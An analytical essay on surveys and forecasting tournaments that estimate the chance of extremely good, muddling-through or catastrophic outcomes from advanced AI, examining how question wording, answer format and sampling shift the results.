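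The table shows results for the two extremes of the five-option question and, in the last column, for the direct question. A dash means the figure does not appear in the text of either Grace and colleagues or Portfolio.

| Survey | People who took part | Extremely good, median | Extremely bad, median | Extremely bad, mean | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
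| 2016 | – | 20% | 5% | – | – |
| 2019 (Zhang and co-authors) | 524 of 2,652 | 20% | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 (17% of those contacted) | 10% | 5% | 14% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 10% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | – | – | – | 10% |

Müller and Bostrom's figures are means, whereas most of the figures quoted from later surveys are medians. Medians need not add up to 100%, because the middle respondent differs from option to option. In the 2019 survey, the medians were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad", which add up to 75%.

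The mean fell from 18% in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 9% in 2023. Comparing the 18% with the 2023 median of 5% would exaggerate the change. Even the fall in means probably reflects who answered more than any change in opinion. In Müller and Bostrom's two groups recruited outside the conferences, the mean was already about 7%, slightly below the 2023 figure. The surveys also defined HLMI differently, which makes any close comparison doubtful.

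Comparisons within the AI Impacts series are safer because its questions have stayed almost the same. The clearest change before 2023 was a fall in the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. The median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. Zhang and co-authors still found a median of 20% for "extremely good" in 2019, so the fall may have happened after that.

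Between 2022 and 2023 the medians for both extremes stayed the same, but the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for "extremely good" also fell slightly, and the three middle options gained what both extremes lost. Researchers gave the extremes less weight on average even though, in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they brought forward their forecast of an even chance of HLMI by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047.

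The change may partly reflect a different sample, because AI Impacts drew respondents from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 2023 respondents from the original two venues, and found that their opinions were very similar to everyone else's. The dropout rate also fell, from 27% of those who started the survey in 2022 to 5% in 2023.

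### What the newest figures add

In the 2024 survey, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated a mean of 16.2% from the 2023 answers to this question, and Portfolio gives 18.3% for 2024.

A small change in opinion can double a median when people answer in round numbers. In 2023, AI Impacts used three versions of the extinction question, and across all three about 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. In 2024 the figure was 51%, so the middle respondent moved from just below the 10% mark to just above it. If few people choose numbers such as 7% or 8%, that shift makes the median jump from 5% to 10%. Concern did rise, since both the mean and the share giving at least 10% went up, but the doubled median exaggerates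 the increase.

The answers also vary widely around the median. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of the 2023 answers to the direct question ran from 0% to 70%. Researchers who publish at the same conferences thus range from seeing no danger at all to thinking disaster more likely than not. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents in 2024 put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more.

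Kauk's main aim was to put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. The models' answers don't amount to agreement from a second group of experts, because almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published estimates in the training data.

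The newest survey describes opinion at the end of 2024, more than 18 months before it was published. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake. Its researchers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. These figures do not show whether the people with the most direct knowledge of the newest systems are more hopeful or more fearful than the rest.

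AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes the results as rough estimates and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable. It still defends the surveys because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers disprove that. This holds even if sampling bias (differences between the people who reply and those who don't) has shifted the exact numbers.

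### Hope and fear in the same answers

Many optimists and pessimists about AI in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave some probability to the opposite extreme, so they do not divide as neatly as public debate often suggests. Although 68% of respondents were net optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Among net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad", and 59% of net pessimists gave at least 5% to "extremely good".

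Headlines usually miss that more than half of the respondents who saw a substantial risk of something like extinction were optimists on the survey's own measure. Net optimists were 68% of respondents, and 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad". These optimists made up about a third of all respondents, out of the 58% who gave "extremely bad" at least that much.

This can be consistent. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI is equally likely to transform the world quickly or to have slow and limited effects. She expects much more extreme results in the first case, and her overall answer is the average across the two cases.

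| Option | If change is fast | If change is slow | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| On balance good | 25% | 45% | 35% |
| More or less neutral | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 20% | 0% | 10% |

She gives good outcomes 60% and bad ones 25%, so she is a net optimist, but she also gives something like human extinction a 10% chance. If new evidence convinced her that fast change was certain, she would raise her probability of an extremely good outcome to 40% and of an extremely bad one to 20%, leaving less for everything in between.

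Real respondents may reason in a similar way. When AI Impacts asked whether machines that did nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, the median answer was "even chance". Someone who expects machines that powerful has reason to expect large effects, but power alone doesn't determine whether those effects will be good. This explanation fits the pattern but is unproven, because nobody asked respondents how they arrived at their five numbers.

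A net optimist does not have to favour building HLMI either, because the survey's measure counts only how likely the outcomes are, not how much they matter. Suppose the invented respondent scores an extremely good outcome, such as rapid flourishing, as +2, a good one as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a bad one as −1. Her expected score is positive if she scores an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, as −2. It turns negative if she scores that outcome below −7, which means she thinks it is more than three and a half times as bad as an extremely good outcome is good. Two people who give identical probabilities could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to build HLMI.

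AI researchers disagree about which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose slower progress over the next five years, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress. Portfolio reports that by the end of 2024, 34% chose slower progress, 29% the current speed and 34% faster progress. Support for "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%.

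### Questions that leave out part of the range

Simpler surveys ask each person to choose a single answer. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll by the Generation Lab, a research company, which asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 20% were extremely optimistic, 52% somewhat optimistic, 15% somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. The 2% is a share of the professors, not the probability they gave to disaster. The invented respondent above would probably have called herself somewhat optimistic, and the results would not have recorded the one in ten chance she gave to catastrophe.

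A smaller poll in October 2026 had gloomier results. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about the long-run effect of AI on humanity. Almost half (48.5%) expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll had so few respondents, and its question was different, so the contrast with the professors is not evidence of a trend. In both polls, as in the AI Impacts surveys, more AI researchers expected good than harm.

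Asking people to name their main worry hides small probabilities of disaster even more thoroughly. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in an open-ended question. Portfolio notes that this does not contradict the AI Impacts results, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more day to day about something else.

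Other surveys ask only about harm, so respondents can't say how likely they think a very good outcome is. Such surveys date back at least to the early 1970s, when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered a question on the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs thought the risk was negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

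The most detailed recent example is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, from disinformation and unemployment to AI-assisted weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the following five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The format resembles that of the AI Impacts question but leaves out good outcomes, so the best possible answer is "negligible" harm.

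The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures look far more pessimistic than a median of 5% or 10% for all time. Most of the difference comes from the definition of "catastrophic", which here covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Forecasting tournaments usually define a global catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times the million-death threshold used here. COVID-19 would easily have counted as catastrophic under the broader definition, since it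 killed several million people and cost far more than $100 billion. Humanity could suffer several such catastrophes in a decade and still be muddling through.

It might actually be expected to suffer them. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance that at least one would cause catastrophic harm within five years would be about 89%. But the risks aren't independent. As Saeri and colleagues note, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts' answers therefore imply a chance between 21.5%, if every other risk struck only alongside the largest one, and near certainty. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the thresholds may not match one another. They say that lasting authoritarian rule over the world, for example, might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million.

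Surveys outside AI have similar gaps. The World Economic Forum asks about the outlook for the world over two and ten years on a scale from calm to stormy. Calm is the best answer available, so someone who expects a golden age has to give the same answer as someone who expects an uneventful decade. Ten years is also far too short for a forecast of humanity's long-run future. Researchers in Oxford asked about the gravest dangers in an informal survey in 2008, but because the survey was about catastrophic risk, its results could not show how respondents divided the remaining probability between utopia and muddling through.

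### What "neutral" says about muddling through

The five-option question does let respondents put probability on a middle outcome, "more or less neutral", which received 17% in Müller and Bostrom's survey. That figure is not an estimate of the chance that humanity muddles through, because the option describes the net effect of one technology rather than the course of civilisation as a whole.

An effect can be neutral because little changes, or because large gains and losses cancel out. AI might cure most diseases while leaving most people with no say in how they are governed, and a respondent might judge the two to be roughly equal. Few people would call that world a continuation of the present. Answers elsewhere in the AI Impacts surveys suggest that most researchers who gave some probability to "neutral" were probably imagining a changed world. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent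 gave an 80% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster 30 years after HLMI.

Muddling through could also be classed as "on balance good" or "on balance bad". A world that became somewhat richer and healthier by dealing with its problems piecemeal would be good without being a utopia, and one that coped poorly with AI would be bad without being a catastrophe. The worries that AI researchers rate most highly are largely problems that a society might handle badly for decades without collapsing. In 2023, 86% of researchers thought that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality.

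If all three middle options count as muddling through, its probability in Müller and Bostrom's survey rises from 17% to 58%. Among the most cited authors it rises from 19% to 72%, and in the general AI group from 12% to 49%. The result therefore depends more on which answers are counted than on which experts are asked. Even the higher figures are only rough limits, since some respondents may have chosen "on balance good" for futures that others would call utopian, and "on balance bad" for lasting decline.

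Uncertainty can also push up the figure for "neutral". Someone with no idea what HLMI would do might put 20% on each option, and the overall means in Müller and Bostrom's survey are not very far from that even split; moving 12 percentage points between options would produce it. A nearly even average can also come from people with firm, opposing views. In a sample of 800 individual answers that Grace and colleagues charted from the 2023 survey, opinions ranged from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. Neither the uncertain respondents nor those with firm, opposing views would be confidently forecasting that civilisation will stay on a middle course.

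The assumption that HLMI will exist excludes another middling future, in which humanity might muddle through for a long time without ever building it. Few experts think this likely. Only seven of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%. But forecasts also depend on how the machines are defined. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 survey forecast an even chance of HLMI by 2042, but an even chance of machines that could do every occupation only by 2098, although the two descriptions sound almost the same. A person who doubts that such machines are coming soon could give "neutral" a very low probability and still expect the next fifty years to look fairly familiar.

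The phrase "in the long run" does not specify a date, so one respondent may picture the year 2100 and another the next ten thousand years. Their answers for the middle options could differ for that reason alone.

A survey could measure muddling through more directly by fixing a date, dropping the assumption about HLMI and describing the middle course in recognisable terms, such as a civilisation with familiar institutions and no collapse. It would also need a separate question about how good that world would be, because some of the people who thought it likely would call it a success, while others, following Bostrom, would call it a catastrophe if it lasted for ever.

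## How wording, answer format and sampling change the answers

AI Impacts can measure how much its wording matters because it randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions. The groups should hold similar opinions on average, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from how the question was asked.

### Three questions about extinction

In 2023 most respondents received one of three versions of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report these answers:

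| Cause and period | People who answered | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

One median is twice the others, but the underlying answers are similar. A small difference around the 10% mark was enough to double the median, as with the rise between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. In groups of this size, the gap between 47% and 51% could be due to chance.

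The median probability was higher for AI ending humanity through loss of control than for AI ending humanity in any way, as it had been in 2022. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. A specific story may seem more probable because it is easier to imagine.

The 100-year limit lowered the share giving at least 10%, as it should, but left the median at 5%. Perhaps respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century. They may also use 5% for any danger that seems small but serious, in which case the stable median reflects habit more than an estimate. All three versions asked for a percentage, so they show that the answers are stable when the description of the event changes, but not whether they would be stable if the answer format changed.

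### When machines will outperform people

The answers about timing are much less stable. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put an even chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it is seven years later than the first group's date and ten years earlier than the second's.

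Anyone who sees an even chance within 17 years should give more than 50% when asked about 20 years. But the group asked about fixed years reached 50%, on average, only at year 34. Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even larger difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but the 50% date for every occupation was 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able, or very nearly able, to do every occupation. The two forecasts were more than 60 years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

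Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to consider four jobs and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Many chose computing or mathematical work, which is close to their own. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

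In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they worked in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This gives the earlier date some support, although success in separate areas might not produce a single machine that can do everything.

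Respondents gave similar answers to the extinction questions, even though these described somewhat different events, which suggests a fairly stable opinion. But their answers to the timing questions were decades apart, although the event described was the same or nearly the same. The date by which they gave the event a 50% chance fell before 2100 under one description and after 2100 under the other, which affects any attempt to turn a conditional forecast into an overall one for this century.

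### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of format comes from an experiment on the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. Alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risks, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. They came mostly from Britain and the United States, according to Williams, who co-wrote an account of the project. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%.

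In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample the odds of some familiar but unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It then asked them to state the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of about 750,000, to about 1 in 15 million.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Asking for a percentage may lead people to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, and the lightning example may lead them to think of very small chances.

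The lower answer is not necessarily better. It implies that human extinction by 2100 is fifty times less likely than the lightning death in the example. It is also about 1,500 times lower than Ord's estimate of existential risk from natural dangers alone over a century, although his estimate includes some catastrophes that leave survivors. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

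If AI researchers are equally suggestible, their median answer of 5% might reflect a belief closer to one in a million. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them believed the chance was tiny. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of such machines gave somewhat higher estimates than the rest, even though they had had more time to compare AI with other unlikely dangers.

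The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the graduates did not choose 0 or 1 either. Their median answer was 5% in one format and a tiny fraction of 1% in the other. The argument based on people who had thought more about AI is stronger, though they may have thought about it because it already worried them. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training may protect researchers from such a large shift. This is plausible, but their survey did not test it, because none of its three extinction questions asked for odds.

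### Who replies

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, which would make the risk estimates too high.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying participants $50, after a trial showed that payment brought in more replies. In 2022 it had varied the affiliations and logos on its invitations and found no systematic effect on response rates, though it says this was not a careful experiment. It also argues that a 15% response rate is respectable, since one analysis of earlier surveys predicted about 10% for a mailing of this size.

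To see which groups were less likely to reply, the researchers looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely than average to reply.

Such gaps distort the result only if the missing groups hold different opinions, and Grace and colleagues found mostly small differences. The median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the sample. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the overall estimate.

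These checks cannot rule out that, within each group, researchers' opinions affected whether they replied, and even a modest bias of this kind would move the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with this view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as their colleagues, they would make up only about half of those invited, and any stronger bias would bring the median below 5%. If they were twice as likely to reply, they would make up about 41%, still a large minority who see a serious risk.

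The best evidence against a strong selection bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%. AI Impacts reasons that people who have barely considered the question are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it, and that they can't be inflating the result.

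This is a good reply to the claim that activists produced the median. But people who have barely considered a question are also the most likely to make up a number on the spot, so their answers may depend heavily on the answer format.

The evidence on people who had thought more about the issue is harder to use because the published figures conflict. Grace and colleagues report in one place that 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance. Elsewhere they report a median of 5% for the same outcome among people who had "thought more". If these are the same people, one of the figures must be wrong.

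Some people may also decline to take part because they think surveys like this do harm. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't answered, and two of the twelve who replied mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve replies are too few to show how common this motive is.

### Audiences that come because of the subject

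*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how different the answers can be when respondents have chosen to attend an event about AI risk. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. About 180 people came, and the study could match 89 of them across surveys taken before and after the event.

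Before Soares spoke, the median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range and the mean was about 50%. Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from one that AI researchers answered with a median of 5% and a mean of 16%.

They had added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which removes the possibility that governments step in. They had also replaced the blank box with seven ranges. The middle range was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", and people unsure what to answer may be drawn to it. Both changes could have raised the estimates, as could more than two years of progress in AI.

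Another question in the same survey used the wording of a 2023 public statement that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with the same wording. The polls took place at different times, but the unusual audience probably accounts for much of the difference.

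The event itself, about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, had a smaller effect. The mean estimate rose by 6 percentage points and the median moved up to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The effect is uncertain because there was no comparison group and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

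Specialists in AI risk also gave high estimates in a survey that a MIRI employee ran in May 2021. He contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at companies, research institutes and a funder, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was 20% that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

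Neither figure is a probability of extinction, because a future much better than the present could still be drastically less good than the best one possible, like the abundant but flawed civilisations that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. One respondent complained of this ambiguity and gave 20% as a compromise between the two readings. Another gave 50% for unintended behaviour by AI, but about 15% on a narrower reading that excluded worlds where AI was not advanced enough to bring about the best future.

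The specialists' answers also ranged from about 2% to 98%. Knowing more about the problem did not bring them close to agreement, though some of the spread may come from reading the question differently.

### Which differences could be artefacts

The specialists' 20–30% and the researchers' 5% could differ because of the people, the wording or both, and we can't tell from the two surveys how much each contributed. Gaps of a few percentage points between other groups that were asked different questions deserve even less weight. The Harvard audience's estimates are so much higher that wording is unlikely to explain all of the difference, especially since that audience also stood out on a question whose wording hadn't changed.

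Changes over time are more trustworthy when the question stays the same. The even-odds date for HLMI shifted by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. That is less than the 17-year gap between the two question formats, but a change of format cannot explain the shift, because the forecast moved by about 12 years even among people who received fixed probabilities in both surveys.

Some researchers who answered the same extinction question in 2023 may have understood it differently, but the answers were too far apart for wording to explain most of the disagreement either.

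Many AI researchers clearly take the danger seriously when asked for a percentage, however the event is described, in both industry and academia, and even if they had hardly considered it before. The level of risk is much less certain, because a single change of format lowered the public's estimate by far more than any groups differed from each other.

Researchers have done less to test how wording affects forecasts of very good futures. In 2023, AI Impacts asked three versions of its extinction question but only one version of the question that includes "extremely good" outcomes, so nobody knows how much the median of 10% for such a future depends on the question's wording.

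## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

Survey respondents may form their opinions in a minute or two, whereas participants in a forecasting tournament work on the questions for weeks or months, argue with one another and can win money for doing well. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on human survival, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It included domain experts and superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, where most questions resolved within about a year. The organisers hoped that debate would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

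The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but that must be a slip, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

### How the tournament worked

The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them counted as experts on AI, biological risks, climate change or nuclear weapons. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director calls the expert group a convenience sample. It represents experts who were willing to give up some of their time over four months, and more of them worked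 on AI than on other risks because more of the questions concerned AI.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions online and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the mixed teams debated and forecast again. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all.

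Everyone answered the core questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

The institute could pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. It set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. One common rule counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance has an expected penalty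 of 0.09 if she says 10%, 0.10 if she says 0% and 0.13 if she says 30%.

This does not work for extinction by 2100. Few people care about a small prize payable in 78 years, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. Survival to 2100 would also barely distinguish a forecaster who had said 3% from one who had said 0.4%, as *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out. Survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

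The institute used reciprocal scoring instead. On each long-run question, participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their reward depended on how well they predicted the two groups' answers. In the invented example below, the superforecasters' median for some disaster is 2% and the experts' is 10%. The simplified score adds up the percentage points by which a participant misses each median, so lower is better.

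| Participant | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 3% | 11% | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Ben | 2% | 2% | 4% | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Chloe | 10% | 9% | 10% | 7 + 0 = 7 |

Ana wins, but her own forecast does not affect the result. Chloe has the same belief about the disaster but comes last because she expected the superforecasters to agree with her. The scores would be the same whether the true risk were 10% or one in a million.

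The method can still encourage accuracy indirectly. If participants expect the other group to reason well, a good way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer. But this depends on the group. Karger says that someone asked to predict the opinion of a random person in New York on a complex topic might do best to guess 50%. And if the superforecasters all share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards the people who predict it.

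Karger and his co-authors tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved soon. A third were paid nothing, a third were paid for accuracy, and a third were paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. Researchers can't yet run the same test on forecasts for 2100, because the outcomes aren't known.

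In the tournament, people who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction caused by AI, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, adds that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight into the future.

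The tournament's best-known figures are the participants' own probabilities, which reciprocal scoring did not reward directly. These figures therefore improve on survey answers mainly because participants spent time on them and debated them, and only partly because of the financial incentives.

### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, probably no event in recorded history would qualify, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if the world's population fell below 5,000. Neither definition includes a permanent tyranny or a permanent plateau, which is one reason Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe is not directly comparable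 with the tournament's forecasts.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows on AI, the experts are specialists in AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did. The groups were much closer on how likely such a catastrophe was to cause human extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. This calculation is rough, because the median answers may come from different people, but it suggests that most of the disagreement was about whether AI would cause a disaster on that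 scale.

By these medians, the chance of reaching 2100 without a global catastrophe is 91% according to the superforecasters and 80% according to the experts. These figures include both muddling through and any very good future that arrives by then. The tournament had no question about utopia, and the closest one was about economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%. Growth that fast would transform the world but might not make it good. The experts evidently gave more weight to both catastrophe and transformative growth, while the superforecasters expected something closer to a continuation of the present.

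In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy weighed the benefits of faster scientific progress against the danger of engineered pandemics. He treated the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for such dangers, while accepting that they might be wrong, and his results depended heavily on which of the two groups' forecasts he used. Karger advises against just taking the midpoint between the groups' forecasts, because the truth need not lie between them. He prefers checking whether a decision changes when one group's forecasts are replaced with the other's.

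### Why so few minds changed

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger gives even this change little weight, because the usual test of statistical significance treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't after months of discussion, and because the experts may have been responding to news about AI safety.

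Uneven dropout also makes the change hard to interpret. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would probably not have changed their minds much. The starting positions may also have been affected by who chose to take part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long made extinction risk a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

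Participants mostly blamed the format. Several who commented on the announcement described slow exchanges with a dozen or so largely anonymous teammates. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a response, forgetting the details in the meantime. Another had wanted to set up calls to find out why teammates disagreed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise among the experts he met, and he couldn't persuade sceptical teammates that recent progress differed from earlier hype.

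Some of the arguments stayed unresolved for a different reason. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. They disagreed about what counts as evidence, so more facts about AI would not have settled the argument.

People who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from nuclear war and biological disasters. Part of this correlation may be rational, since advanced AI could make other weapons more dangerous. People's general beliefs about how fragile or resilient civilisation is may also affect all their estimates. If so, discussing AI alone would leave much of their disagreement unaddressed.

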